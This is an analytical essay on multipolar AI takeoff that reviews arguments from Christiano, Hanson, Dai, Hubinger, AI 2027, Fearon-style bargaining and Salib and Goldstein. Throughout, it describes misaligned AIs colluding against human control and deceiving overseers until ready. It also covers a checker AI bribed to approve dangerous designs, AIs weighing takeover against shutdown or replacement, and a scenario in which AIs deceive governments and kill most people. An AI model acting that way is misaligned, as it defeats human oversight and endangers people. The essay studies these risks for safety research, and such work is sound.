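Christiano gave a similar example. He estimated that if the average saver reinvests 99 per cent and he reinvests 95 per cent, his share of the world would fall by about half while the economy grew 10,000-fold. The formula above gives a fall of only about 30 per cent, which makes his point a little stronger. He added that taxes usually move far more than this from heavy savers to light ones, and that the losses from war are larger still.

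A patient agent that wants to benefit people in the distant future can reinvest everything now, grow as fast as an AI that values only growth, and spend later. It gives up very little influence by doing so. Competition alone cannot eliminate it, because until it starts to spend, it behaves just like the AI that values only growth.

People can't postpone all their consumption until after a takeoff, but keeping them alive would take a shrinking share of a growing economy. At 30 per cent a year an economy grows a thousandfold in about 26 years, and 0.1 per cent of it would then equal the whole of the original economy. Consumption is a greater handicap at the start. Christiano put the world's savings rate at only about 25 per cent. A group that reinvested a quarter of its income would grow by 7.5 per cent a year, and after ten years a group that reinvested everything would be nearly seven times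 as large. Critch accepted that supporting humans would cost little in the long run, but he was concerned about the early part of a takeoff, when ignoring human values might bring a quick advantage. The arithmetic partly supports his concern if people insist on consuming most of what they produce throughout the takeoff, but supports it much less if they are willing to live at roughly today's standard while their AIs reinvest the rest.

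The patient strategy also works only if property is secure. An agent that plans to spend its wealth in a century gains nothing if a larger rival takes that wealth after fifty years. Christiano regarded insecure property, a race to claim resources in space, and wars between high-saving and low-saving blocs as the most obvious ways such competition could cause harm. A treaty could deal with all three, but only if the parties could enforce it.

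### Hanson's Malthusian model

The reinvestment example assumes that everyone earns a surplus. Hanson, who argued against Yudkowsky that growth would spread across the economy, built a model in 2001 in which many workers earn no surplus. The result is Malthusian, after the economist Thomas Malthus, who argued that human populations tend to grow until they have only just enough food. Human populations take decades to double, but manufacturers can produce machine workers as fast as they can build computers. If a machine worker earns more than it costs to run, someone has a reason to make another, and the new workers push wages down until the surplus is gone.

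If a machine can do a job for $10 an hour that pays a person $30, companies keep adding machines until the job pays about $10. If the cost of computing then halves every two years, the wage falls with it, to about 31 cents after ten years. The economy grows much faster than it does today, so anyone who owns a fair share of the machines could become very rich, but a person with only their labour to sell could not live on the wage.

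Selection would be harsh among machine workers that own nothing. An AI that earns just enough to pay for its computer can't keep paying if it gives 5 per cent of its earnings to charity, and one that gives nothing soon takes its place. But an AI that owns land or computers has an income beyond its wages, and can spend some of it without going bankrupt. The patient agent is therefore safest if it has property before copying drives wages down to the minimum. Who controls the copying also matters a great deal, because a government that limited the number of copies could keep wages above that minimum if other governments did the same.

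### Whether values and competition come apart

The patient agent must also still have the same values when it finally uses the resources it has saved. Many writers on AI expect this to be easy for machines, because a sufficiently able AI will design successors that share its values exactly. They expect that competition will then stop changing what the powerful want, and that whatever mixture of values exists at that point will shape the future permanently.

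One essayist argues that AIs that take time to make sure their successors share their values will lose to AIs that don't, but puts the chance that this is wrong at over 30 per cent. An AI that cares what its successors value must check each new design before handing over power, which an AI willing to accept any successor can skip. Suppose each new design is 10 per cent more able than the last. A line of AIs that replaces itself every month is about three times as able after a year, while one that spends an extra month checking each design is less than twice as able. The faster line wins, although its latest member may no longer have the same goals as its first.

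Human history has rough parallels. Countries that founded colonies often lost control of them, but some of the colonies became very powerful and spread their founders' language and customs. Devout people sometimes avoid learning things that might shake their faith, and end up with less knowledge and influence as a result. But an agent that is careless about stability can end up with successors that are nothing like it, in which case it hasn't really increased the number of agents like itself. The essayist therefore expects competition to favour moderate stability, and less of it wherever there are unclaimed resources or untried designs, both of which would be plentiful in a takeoff.

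Unlike people, AIs can copy themselves exactly. This is an advantage, but an exact copy is no more capable than the original. To keep up with rivals that are improving, an AI has to change, and nobody yet knows how to change a large model while guaranteeing that its values stay the same. Some theorists imagine an AI that stores its goals in a separate part, which it could leave alone while rebuilding everything else, but present systems have no such part. If future AIs solve this problem early in a takeoff, checking that a changed AI has kept its values will become easy, and the argument for continued competition will become much weaker. A singleton could also end the competition, although rivalry might continue among its own components.

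If competition continues to shape AIs' values, plans to let an aligned AI gather power first and serve humans later are likely to fail, because the AI would have to stay loyal through an enormous number of redesigns. Other fixed aims would be hard to preserve for the same reason. An AI that turns everything into paperclips, the stock example of a dangerous AI, would struggle to keep its successors devoted to paperclips. The essayist guesses that a future run by the AIs that emerge from such competition would be about a tenth as good as one under human control. This is a personal judgement, and someone who sees no value in a world without people would put the figure at zero.

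### How many competitors selection needs

Beren Millidge (2026) calls the unipolar outcome "AI monotheism" and the multipolar one "AI polytheism". He thinks competition could make even well-aligned AIs less aligned over time. If friendly AIs spend part of their effort helping people, AIs that put all of theirs into building colony ships will reach most of the stars first. Values could also drift without selection, as AIs learn from one another and change their minds. Many more of the possible changes would weaken AIs' concern for humans than strengthen it, so even random changes would probably do harm.

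Millidge also sees advantages in polytheism. Developers could learn from the faults of early AIs and correct them in later ones, which they couldn't do if the first AI took over the world. A few dangerous AIs might do only limited damage, as criminals do in a well-run society, if most of the others were aligned and attack wasn't much easier than defence. But both advantages depend on the later AIs being better aligned, and the drift he describes would make them less aligned. Developers would therefore have to correct faults faster than competition introduces them.

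Millidge also distinguishes between a world with a few powerful AIs and one with an almost unlimited number. Selection works well when thousands of AIs can vary, fail and be replaced, but poorly when there are only three, because each may survive for centuries. The outcome then depends more on the deals they make. In the fast version of Critch's story, the three companies covering the Earth with factories avoid war by dividing the planet and the space above it into three sectors.

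## The view that powerful AIs would act together and leave humans out

The three companies at the end of Critch's fast story divide the Earth among themselves without consulting its inhabitants. Some researchers expect something similar whenever several AIs become far more capable than people. The AIs might want different things, but each could gain more from a deal with the others than from a war, and none would need to include humans in the deal. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) imagined twenty superintelligences with different goals, plus humanity. He thought the obvious equilibrium was that the twenty "cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

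There are three independent reasons to expect powerful AIs to act together and leave humans out. They may be near-copies of one another. Even if they aren't, they may be able to make agreements more easily and reliably than people can. And misaligned AIs may all face the same obstacle, human control.

### Near-copies

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argued in 2020 that the powerful AIs in a takeoff will probably be alike, even if the takeoff is slow and many organisations take part. He expected most organisations to rent the first advanced model instead of training their own, because copying a model is much cheaper than training one. A government that doesn't trust a foreign model might train a rival, but it would probably copy the method that had already worked, because a failed training run is very expensive. Developers will then use each model to help build the next, and this tends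 to pass on the earlier model's aims, good or bad. Less careful groups will eventually be able to build something equivalent, but by then the leading systems will be well ahead.

If Hubinger is right, the AIs will all be aligned or all be misaligned, to about the same degree, and they will find it easy to cooperate. Misaligned AIs could behave well until they were all ready to act at once, so people would not get a warning from one AI trying early and failing. But similarity alone is only a reason to expect the AIs to act together. If the first model is aligned, its copies and successors would act together on behalf of people.

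Several critics replied that shared methods can still produce models with different goals. One expected the algorithms to be similar but the fine-tuning (further training for a particular job) to differ, as it did when companies adapted GPT-3 to different tasks. Hubinger answered that once a model is general enough to do all the jobs, fine-tuning mostly determines which job it does and doesn't change its goals. Neither had evidence from systems that capable. The critic also asked why misaligned AIs would share goals. An unintended goal is an accident of training, so two companies that follow the same recipe may end up with AIs that have different goals.

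Even exact copies of an AI can have opposed aims, as when one bargains for a buyer and another for the seller. Humans have very similar brains and still go to war. Hubinger accepted that AIs working for different people would have opposed aims, but he thought bargaining between them would be less dangerous than bargaining between aligned and misaligned AIs.

The critics also thought people would probably get some warning, because they expected a deceptive AI to try something smaller first, such as tricking a chief executive into handing over the company's money. Another commenter replied that AIs might learn to deceive people, and to judge their own chances, before they were able to take over the world, in which case their first serious attempt would succeed. Both predictions could be right, since people might discover many small frauds and still miss the larger plan.

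Similarity is a good reason to expect copies of one model to act together when they share a goal, but a weaker reason to expect the same of models from different companies. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a scenario written around the start of 2026, starts by observing that a few companies seemed to be competing for the lead. Its author expects that more leading companies would mean a wider variety of powerful AIs, each with its own tendencies. Those AIs would need some kind of agreement to form a coalition.

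### Merging and joint successors

Two companies that want to cooperate can trade or merge. Trade involves haggling, enforcing contracts and missing good deals because each side hides what it knows. A merger avoids some of these costs but adds others, because managers don't always do what the owners want. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, argued that AIs could merge without the extra costs. Two AIs would build a third and transfer all their information and property to it. The new AI would try to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions (the scores they give to possible outcomes):

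joint score = w × first AI's score + (1 − w) × second AI's score

where w is a number between 0 and 1 that the two have agreed on. Each of the original AIs would only have to check the new one while they were building it. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running, and concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton.

Choosing the weights is hard because the resulting split of resources also depends on how each AI's score rises with the number of machines. Suppose one AI wants telescopes, the other wants particle colliders, each scores one point per machine of the kind it wants, and all the machines cost the same. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the successor gets the highest joint score by building only telescopes, and the second AI gets nothing. If each AI's score instead rises with the square root of the number of machines,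 the successor builds about 69 telescopes for every 31 colliders. AIs that value each extra machine as much as the last would therefore do better to write a fixed division of resources into the successor's goals.

Some AIs might be unable to merge but able to rewrite their own goals. A group of them could agree to adopt the same combined goal and have a trusted third party check that each had done so. Dai noted that this might not produce a singleton, because when only two groups remain, there is no third party left to check.

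*Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (Dai, 2019) draws two consequences. The first answers Hanson, who had compared humans in a world of far more able robots to people choosing a country to retire to. Humans would have few skills to offer, but they could live well if the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai replied that AIs able to merge would have no reason to use laws among themselves, so preserving today's legal institutions would probably do little for humans. The second is that an AI that lets people shut it down or change it apparently couldn't merge with one that doesn't. If merging is a large advantage, keeping an AI under human control would put it at a disadvantage against AIs that nobody controls.

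AIs might also make deals by inspecting each other. In Yudkowsky's example, people ask one AI, which secretly wants to make paperclips, to check the designs of another, which secretly wants to make staples. The designer commits to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. If the checker can verify this commitment, it has a strong reason to approve a dangerous design. Humans can't make this deal because they can't verify the commitment. In a simpler version, the designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its design, and the checker can see that the new AI would divide the universe between them.

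All these deals depend on setting or reading an AI's goals reliably, which nobody can yet do, and an AI good at proving its honesty might also be good at faking the proof. One sceptic added that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees and will probably improve gradually. That would give people some time to notice early, clumsy attempts at collusion, though it doesn't show that AIs will never be able to act as one. A joint successor seems the most plausible of the proposals, because the parties can inspect it as they build it and don't have to trust each other's existing code.

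### Human control as a shared obstacle

Some safety plans rely on AIs having different aims. If AIs are misaligned with people, they are probably misaligned with one another, so developers could have one AI supervise another and reward the supervisor for reporting trouble. In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Ruthenis argues that this would fail. Humans hold resources that all the AIs want, and none of the AIs cares about humans for their own sake, so the AIs could take the resources together and divide them later. An AI could offer humans a place in the bargain, but then the AIs would have to share with one more party.

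Ruthenis finds the arguments about merging and inspection plausible but thinks a coalition could form without either. Powerful parties who hate each other often cooperate at the expense of weaker ones, such as oligarchs who fear one another but exploit the same population, or rival colonial powers. He thinks this happens because the powerful talk to each other much more often, and with much better understanding, than they do to the weak.

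He illustrates this with a tribe whose land attracts two industrial nations. The nations are old enemies, so a clever member of the tribe offers to lead one to the land's resources and the other into a trap, in return for protection. It's a reasonable offer, and the first nation considers it. But its diplomats meet the enemy's diplomats many times before they next meet the tribe. They hint at the offer to win small concessions, and the enemy works out what is going on and soon makes a better offer. The two nations then divide the land between them.

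The story shows how weaker parties lose out, but a tribe that has just met two industrial nations is in a worse position than humans would be at the start of a takeoff. People own the data centres and power stations, and they can switch an AI off. The comparison becomes closer once AIs run the factories and advise the generals. Ruthenis also assumes that none of the AIs cares about people at all. A commenter objected that partly aligned AIs might form a coalition around human interests, much as the democracies did in the Second World War, and that the misaligned AIs would then have to form their own. Whether humans get left out would depend heavily on which coalition was stronger.

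### The treaty in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* contains the most detailed story of such a coalition. It is a scenario rather than evidence, and its authors wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, starting over many times until they had a version they found plausible. In one of its two endings, a fictional American company called OpenBrain ignores signs that its AI, Agent-4, is working against it. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of the company.

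By early 2028 China's leading AI, DeepCent-2, is slightly superhuman. It alone understands what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same if it had the chance. The two have somewhat different goals, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Each tells its own country's military that the other country is building terrible weapons. Both governments respond by giving the AIs special zones full of robot factories, which produce a million robots a month by the end of the year.

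In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs propose a peace treaty under which a single new AI, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Both governments believe it will want America and China to flourish. The two AIs design it together, and it instead pursues a compromise between their own goals. Humans live in luxury for several months. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 decides that humans are in the way and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

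The handover removes much of the need for trust. Suppose the two sides have replaced 30 per cent of their old AIs when one of them breaks the agreement. That side must fight all of its rival's machines as well as the 30 per cent of its own that already run the new AI. Either side could hide a few data centres, but once most of its machines run the new AI, those machines will help to find them. Cheating therefore gets harder as the handover proceeds, and the risk is greatest at the beginning.

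*AI 2027 Response*, a critique of the scenario, calls the cooperation between the two AIs implausible because their power is so unequal and negotiation would be difficult. It also points out that the scenario has only two serious competitors, when several other American companies would probably still matter. By mid-2028 Agent-5 is far beyond the best humans in every field, which raises the question of why it would share anything with the much weaker DeepCent-2. One possible reason is that DeepCent-2 could expose it to the Chinese government or help China fight. In that case, humans would still affect the bargain without taking part in it.

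### A bargaining example

Whether rivals fight or settle is an old question in the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, started from the puzzle that war is costly and risky, so there should usually be some settlement that both sides prefer. Suppose two AIs contest a prize worth 100, each would win a war with probability one half, and war would destroy 20 of the prize. Each then expects

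0.5 × (100 − 20) = 40

from fighting. Any split that gives both more than 40 is better for both than war. They could agree on 50 each, or 45 and 55, and would have 20 more to share than if they fought.

Unequal strength changes the terms of the settlement, but not whether one exists:

| Stronger AI's chance of winning | It expects from war | Weaker AI expects from war | Stronger AI's share in a settlement both prefer |
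|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 40 | 40 | between 40 and 60 |
| 75 per cent | 60 | 20 | between 60 and 80 |
| 90 per cent | 72 | 8 | between 72 and 92 |

This partly answers the objection about Agent-5 and DeepCent-2. An AI with a one-in-ten chance of winning can still expect a small share, as long as the other side would lose something by beating it and both sides keep their promises.

If the evenly matched case also includes humans who can't affect who wins or how much a war destroys, the AIs can split the whole 100 between themselves. Humans can ask for 10, but neither AI loses anything by refusing, so the humans get nothing.

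Humans have something to bargain with if they can change the odds. Suppose their help would raise either AI's chance of winning to 75 per cent, and that the AIs always settle halfway between the most and the least that both would accept. An AI with human help then gets 70 out of 100 instead of 50, so it would give up to 20 for the help. Its rival would be left with 30. But the rival could offer the first AI 65 to drop the humans and keep 35 for itself. The first AI would accept unless the humans were willing to help for less than 5. The humans could then take their help to the rival, which would rather have most of 70 than 35. A better offer can upset any division until some of the parties can make binding promises. If the AIs can make such promises to each other and humans can't take part, the AIs can end the bidding by agreeing to leave humans out. Humans therefore need to be able to change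 the odds to get a share here, but that may not be enough.

Humans could also make leaving them out worse for the AIs. If humans could cut off the electricity and destroy 30 of the prize, the AIs would together give up as much as 30 to prevent it. But if the AIs could seize the power stations first and lose only 5 by doing so, they would give up no more than 5. Control over the electricity gives humans bargaining power only while it is hard to remove, and if that power is large, every AI has a reason to help remove it.

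The 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project includes a deal between AIs that gives humans a share of space. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal it and joins forces with China's AI, Deep-1, later renamed Deep-2. They put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent. Their opponent, the American AI Elara-3, is aligned with its makers and has far more computing power. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war, but they could kill a great many people with conventional and biological weapons, and Elara-3 wants to avoid that. The three AIs agree that Deep-2 will get 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 25 per cent, and Elara-3 25 per cent to use on behalf of America and its allies. Humans also keep the Earth.

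Humans get their quarter because an AI that can change the odds bargains for them. They get less than their side's strength would suggest because their side has more to lose from a war. China's rulers, who have no aligned AI, learn too late that Deep-2 has betrayed them. This deal also depends on a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1. The author borrowed the idea from *AI 2027* after two other endings ran into problems, and wasn't sure whether this reflected something about the world or only a lack of imagination. The similarity between the scenarios is therefore little reason to expect a joint successor in reality.

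### Why the AIs might fail to agree

Fearon found two main reasons why rational states fight even though both would be better off settling. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a reason to misrepresent it. If each AI in the example believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects 56 from war, and no split of 100 gives both that much. A settlement is possible only if their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to no more than 125 per cent.

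AIs could reduce this problem by letting each other inspect their code, which states can't do with their generals' minds. But to prove it can break into a rival's computers, an AI may have to reveal the security hole it would use, which the rival can then fix. Even very capable AIs might therefore hide the strengths they would lose by demonstrating them, and so misjudge each other.

Fearon's other reason is that states may be unable to commit to a deal. Two AIs might agree to split the prize equally, but nothing stops one from attacking next week if it finds a better weapon. Powell (2006) argued that the wars some people blame on indivisible prizes, such as a holy city, really result from commitment problems too. A coin toss for such a prize would be worth 50 to each AI on average, compared with 40 from war, but the loser might fight anyway.

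Commitment is hardest when power is shifting. Suppose the AIs are evenly matched today, but one is growing so fast that it will have a 90 per cent chance of winning a war next year. If they wait until then to agree on a division, the weaker AI can hope for 28 at most. It expects 40 from fighting now, so it attacks. The growing AI would promise it 45 to prevent the attack, but keeping that promise next year would leave the growing AI with 55, when it could expect 72 from a war. *The Causes of War*, a set of lecture notes on Fearon's approach, lists preventive war and power transitions among its applications. A takeoff could involve larger and faster shifts in power than states have ever experienced.

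A joint successor could solve this problem if the AIs finished building it before their relative power changed much. In the 2026 scenario, they need nearly a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. For the first few months, the treaty shuts down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cuts the fast connections between the remaining chips, so that nobody can train a stronger AI. This is so expensive that some people fear economic collapse. Later, devices that check what each server is doing replace these measures, and the data centres gradually come back online. The treaty also requires inspections by many governments, so humans could still wreck the agreement before it became secure.

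Early commitments to threats are another obstacle. If one AI can visibly and permanently bind itself to reject anything below 58, its rival does best to accept the remaining 42, since war is worth only 40. But if both bind themselves this way before either learns what the other has done, their demands total 116 out of 100 and they must fight. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) suggests that an AI might change its own goals to become better at bargaining, promising and threatening, and at resisting blackmail. This would work only if other AIs could see at least part of its goals. The ability that makes an AI's promises believable would therefore make its threats believable too, and an AI that moved first could gain by making threats.

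Merging is a better answer to broken promises than to these threats, because the AIs must still agree on the weights before they build anything. About ten years after Dai proposed merging, a commenter thought AIs would find enforcement fairly easy but bargaining hard, since nobody has found a generally fair way to choose among possible deals or a clear line between bargaining and extortion. Greater intelligence might help, but it isn't clear that it would be enough.

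Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, likewise argue that highly capable AIs might not avoid conflicts that are harmful by their own standards. They add that a conflict could be terrible for people but do the AIs very little harm. If a war would destroy only things that humans need, such as farmland and clean water, each AI in the example expects 50 from fighting, and no split is better for both than war.

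## The view that rivalry among AIs protects humans

Some researchers expect people to be safer if several AIs are powerful at once. Although a war between AIs could kill a great many people, an AI with no rivals could do whatever it liked with everyone. If there were several, each would have a reason to stop the others from taking over, the failure of one would leave the rest in place, and humans might find allies among them.

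### A balance of power

The essay *Multipolar AI is Underrated* lists what could go wrong if one organisation controlled the most advanced AI. The organisation's mistakes would affect everyone at once. It would probably test its system less thoroughly than a market of rivals would, and so be more likely to miss signs that the system was deceiving people. Ambitious people would compete to run the organisation, and the most ruthless might win. Rival countries that expected to lose everything to it might attack before it was ready.

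If one AI ran every electricity grid in the world, a fault in its training could lead it to shut them all down, and no other system could help. If ten different AIs each ran a tenth of the grids, such a fault in one would black out a tenth of the world, and the other nine could help restore power. This protects people only if the faults are independent, and ten AIs built by the same method could all have the same fault.

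The essay also describes the dangers of having many AIs. More groups could get biological weapons and the means to attack computer networks, some AI might be attempting a takeover at any given time, and competition could trap everyone in a situation nobody wants. Its argument from history may not apply to AIs. Concentrated power has often led to totalitarian rule, and divided power has usually served people better, but the rivals in those cases were governments and institutions that needed people to work and fight for them, and rival AIs might not need people for either.

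Humans would be much weaker than the AIs, but Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that small states often influence larger ones by joining alliances. Human support would be most valuable at the start of a takeoff, while people still owned the data centres and commanded the armies. An AI could earn people's trust by reporting a rival's plans. The AIs might ally against humans instead, unless one of them had more to gain from human help.

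### How many allies are enough

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of being aligned. If one AI defeats all the others, humans have a 10 per cent chance of getting an aligned ruler. If a large number of AIs survive, about a tenth of them will be aligned and can speak up for humans. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think humans are more likely to survive in the second case.

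Whether they are right depends on how many aligned AIs it takes to protect people. With ten equally powerful AIs, each aligned or misaligned independently of the others, the chances are:

| Aligned AIs needed, out of ten | Chance of having at least that many |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65 per cent |
| 2 | 26 per cent |
| 3 | 7 per cent |
| 5 | 0.2 per cent |

Ten AIs are therefore safer than one if one or two aligned AIs can protect humanity, but more dangerous if it takes three. Having more AIs makes the result more extreme. Out of a thousand, about a hundred will be aligned, so humans are almost certainly safe if protecting them takes fifty aligned AIs, and almost certainly not if it takes two hundred.

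Having more AIs helps much more when alignment usually works. If each AI independently has a 90 per cent chance of being aligned, and an aligned majority is enough to protect people, ten AIs give a 99.8 per cent chance of safety, compared with 90 per cent for one. But if the AIs are so similar that they are all aligned or all misaligned together, ten are no safer than one.

### Why an AI might rebel early

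Rivalry might also protect people by forcing dangerous AIs to act before they are ready. An AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips and an AI that wants to fill it with pencils can't both succeed, so each is a threat to the other. Companies keep releasing new models and replacing old ones, so an AI that plans to seize power can't wait indefinitely, because a newer AI with different goals may overtake it. It might therefore rebel while people can still defeat it.

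If the AI cares only about taking over, it should rebel now when

chance of success now > chance of surviving until later × chance of success later

Suppose an AI has a 5 per cent chance of taking over today and would have a 40 per cent chance in five years. If it has only a 10 per cent chance of lasting five years without being replaced or overtaken, waiting gives it a 4 per cent chance overall, so it rebels today and probably fails. If it has a 50 per cent chance of lasting five years, waiting gives it a 20 per cent chance, so it waits.

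The comparison can also depend on how fast the AI improves. Suppose an AI starts alone, with a 1 per cent chance of defeating humanity, and that once humans are gone the surviving AIs fight a final war that each is equally likely to win. If its chance against humans doubles every year while the number of AIs grows by half, it should wait nearly seven years, when it is sure to defeat humanity and has about a 7 per cent chance of winning the final war. If its chance against humans instead grows by half every year while the number of AIs doubles, its overall chance falls from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent after five years, so it should attack at once. AIs that improve slowly therefore have the most reason to attack early, even when they will probably lose.

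If many AIs were in this position, people would see a series of failed rebellions and have time to respond. But a failed rebellion could kill thousands of people. A cleverer AI might also try to gain time to gather strength, for example by tricking a rival into an attack that killed a few hundred people, so that frightened governments would block new AIs.

The argument assumes that each AI wants everything and expects to lose everything to its successors. An AI has less reason to rush into a gamble if it would be content with a modest share, if its successor will have the same goals, or if it can agree on a compromise with other AIs.

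Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studied a related choice for a single AI, which can cooperate with humans or permanently remove their ability to shut it down. The AI earns a reward of 1 at each step and values the next step's reward at 99 per cent of this one's. If humans have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down at each step, the value of cooperating is

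1 / (1 − 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 50

A takeover is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses in the attempt, so the AI prefers it to cooperating if those losses are below about 49. But Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it can fail and leave the AI with nothing, the AI needs a better than 51 per cent chance of success, even if the attempt itself causes no losses. If rivals raise the risk of shutdown or replacement to 10 per cent a step, cooperating is worth only about 9, and a 10 per cent chance of success is enough to make a takeover attempt worthwhile.

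Pressure from rivals thus makes an AI more willing to take a bad gamble. That helps humans if early attempts to take control are weak, but hurts them if even a weak attempt could cause a catastrophe. Offering AIs a more secure future would make them less willing to gamble, because they would have something to lose.

### Law, property and trade

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose to do this through law. They would let advanced AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. Under present law an AI is its owner's property, and a company can shut it down or retrain it if its goals differ from the company's. An AI that expects this has a reason to strike first, and so do humans who expect the AI to strike. Salib and Goldstein illustrate the problem with these payoffs:

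| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so they fight and get 1,000 each when they could have had 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which depends on how the payoffs rank and not on their exact values.

Threats of punishment don't help, because an AI that already expects humans to destroy it has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be shut down might help a little. In one of Salib and Goldstein's examples, an AI with this right gets a payoff of 1,500 from obeying humans, compared with 1,000 from going to war. But this peace is fragile, because the AI would fight if obedience were worth only 900 to it, and humans might withdraw the right as soon as it became inconvenient.

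Trade is more promising because it makes both sides richer. A contract in which humans and AIs promise not to destroy each other would be worthless, since the destroyed side could not sue. But they could make billions of small contracts, such as one that gives an AI computing time in return for a cancer drug. If trade doubles the value of peace to 6,000 for each side, peace is worth more than the 5,000 that either would gain by attacking a peaceful partner.

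War remains possible even then. If either side expects the other to attack, its best reply is still to attack, because a payoff of 1,000 is better than nothing. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs legal rights would also help here, by showing them that humans intend to cooperate. A long record of small deals could build trust on both sides.

Humans could have something to sell even if AIs were better at every job. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. She would lose $500 in earnings by doing it herself, so she pays an accountant $300 to do it more slowly. An AI with too few computer chips might similarly pay people to maintain its servers so that it could save its chips for harder problems. The argument fails if humans have nothing left to trade.

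The arguments so far would apply even if there were only one AI. Salib and Goldstein treat all AIs as a single player, and suggest that the many copies of the first advanced AI may behave as one. *Against Coercion* (2026) adds an argument that depends on rivalry, which is that AIs would want property rights to protect them from one another as well as from humans. If the same courts protect an AI's data centre and a person's house, an AI that destroys the courts to get the house also puts its data centre at risk. But this gives an AI little reason to protect humans if it can settle its disputes with other AIs privately. The courts would also need enough force to make powerful AIs obey.

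Rights could make AIs more dangerous by letting them earn money and buy weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that the law could grant an AI rights only as long as it doesn't increase its power to harm people. They would also deny AIs any right to copy themselves, improve themselves or keep secrets, partly because an AI that coordinated with a huge number of its own copies might no longer need peace with humans. They expect rights to matter mainly for AIs of middling power, since people can control weak ones without granting them rights, and very strong ones would have no reason to bargain. They argue that war with middling AIs is likely without rights, so granting rights can at worst delay it or make it more destructive. But if their model is wrong and an AI would have stayed peaceful without rights, giving it wealth might create a new danger.

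Some experts also worry that AI rights would make it illegal to switch off a dangerous system. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) answers that courts constantly balance rights against each other and could do so here. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) notes that people can take an AI offline temporarily without permanently harming it. A law could therefore allow an immediate pause and require a hearing before anyone deleted the AI. Such a law would do little good against an AI that had already copied itself to computers its owners didn't control.

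### When attack is easier than defence

Every additional powerful AI is another possible source of catastrophe. If each AI has a 1 per cent chance per year of launching an attack that devastates humanity, the risk over ten years is about 10 per cent with one AI and 63 per cent with ten. But if defences stop 19 out of 20 such attacks, the risk with ten AIs falls to about 5 per cent, which is lower than the risk with one AI and no defences.

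The balance between attack and defence varies by weapon. Software engineers can make some programs very hard to break into. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, a small operating-system core that isolates the parts of a computer system, so that breaking into one part doesn't give an attacker the rest. Its developers proved mathematically that the isolation works, but most software has no such proof. In April 2026, according to Salib and Goldstein, Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release publicly because it was so good at finding and exploiting security holes. Defenders can use the same ability to fix the holes if they get it before attackers do. Biological attacks may be harder to stop, because a new virus can spread while factories are still making the vaccine.

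Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also warn that humanity might become a "civilian casualty" of long conflicts between AIs, even if many of the AIs were aligned. They expect several AIs to be safer than one only if such conflicts are rare. Small states have often suffered in wars between larger powers. Britain entered the First World War after Germany invaded Belgium, and Belgium was on the winning side, but German troops occupied most of the country for four years.

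Being useful to one AI could also make humans a target for another. If people keep the power stations running for one side, the other side has a reason to bomb those stations. An alliance therefore protects humans only if their ally can defend them from attack rather than just retaliate afterward.

### One AI that prefers to fight

Saklakov argues that no stable peace is possible between one AI and one human authority if both know that the AI would lose nothing by attacking. The humans would try to shut it down before it could attack. He conjectures, without proof, that among several AIs, a single one with nothing to lose by seizing power could destabilise the whole system, because others would have to react and the conflict would spread.

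If the conjecture is true, peace becomes less likely with each new AI. If each of twenty AIs independently has a 95 per cent chance of preferring peace, the chance that all of them do is 36 per cent.

But whether an AI gains by attacking depends on what the others would do. An AI that could easily defeat humanity might lose badly to humanity and nineteen other AIs. If it came close to winning, each of the others would have a reason to join forces against it, even if they had been enemies. Saklakov's model can't represent this, because every takeover in it succeeds. The conjecture therefore seems too strong if it means that one aggressive AI makes a general war inevitable. It is more plausible as a warning that a coalition may form too late, or win only after terrible damage. European coalitions, for example, defeated Napoleon only after more than a decade of war.

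Deterrence also works badly on an AI that expects to be shut down soon anyway. The pressure that makes AIs rebel early could therefore weaken the balance of power meant to restrain them. A legal guarantee that a company will store its old models instead of deleting them might reduce this pressure, if the models cared about survival and believed the guarantee.

### The number and mix of AIs

Two powerful AIs are probably too few for rivalry to protect humans. If one fails or loses a war, the other rules alone, and if they make a deal, humans have no third AI to turn to. Thousands may be too many, because people and other AIs would struggle to watch them all and any one of them might start a catastrophe. The argument looks strongest for perhaps five to twenty AIs, though that range is a rough guess and depends heavily on how good the defences are.

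The AIs' relative strength matters at least as much as their number. No AI should be able to defeat all the others together, and the aligned ones need enough combined power to defend humans. The AIs should also be different enough that they don't all fail at once, but not so opposed that they are constantly at war. It would help if the misaligned ones had limited goals, such as controlling one galaxy rather than all of them, because humans could coexist with them more easily.

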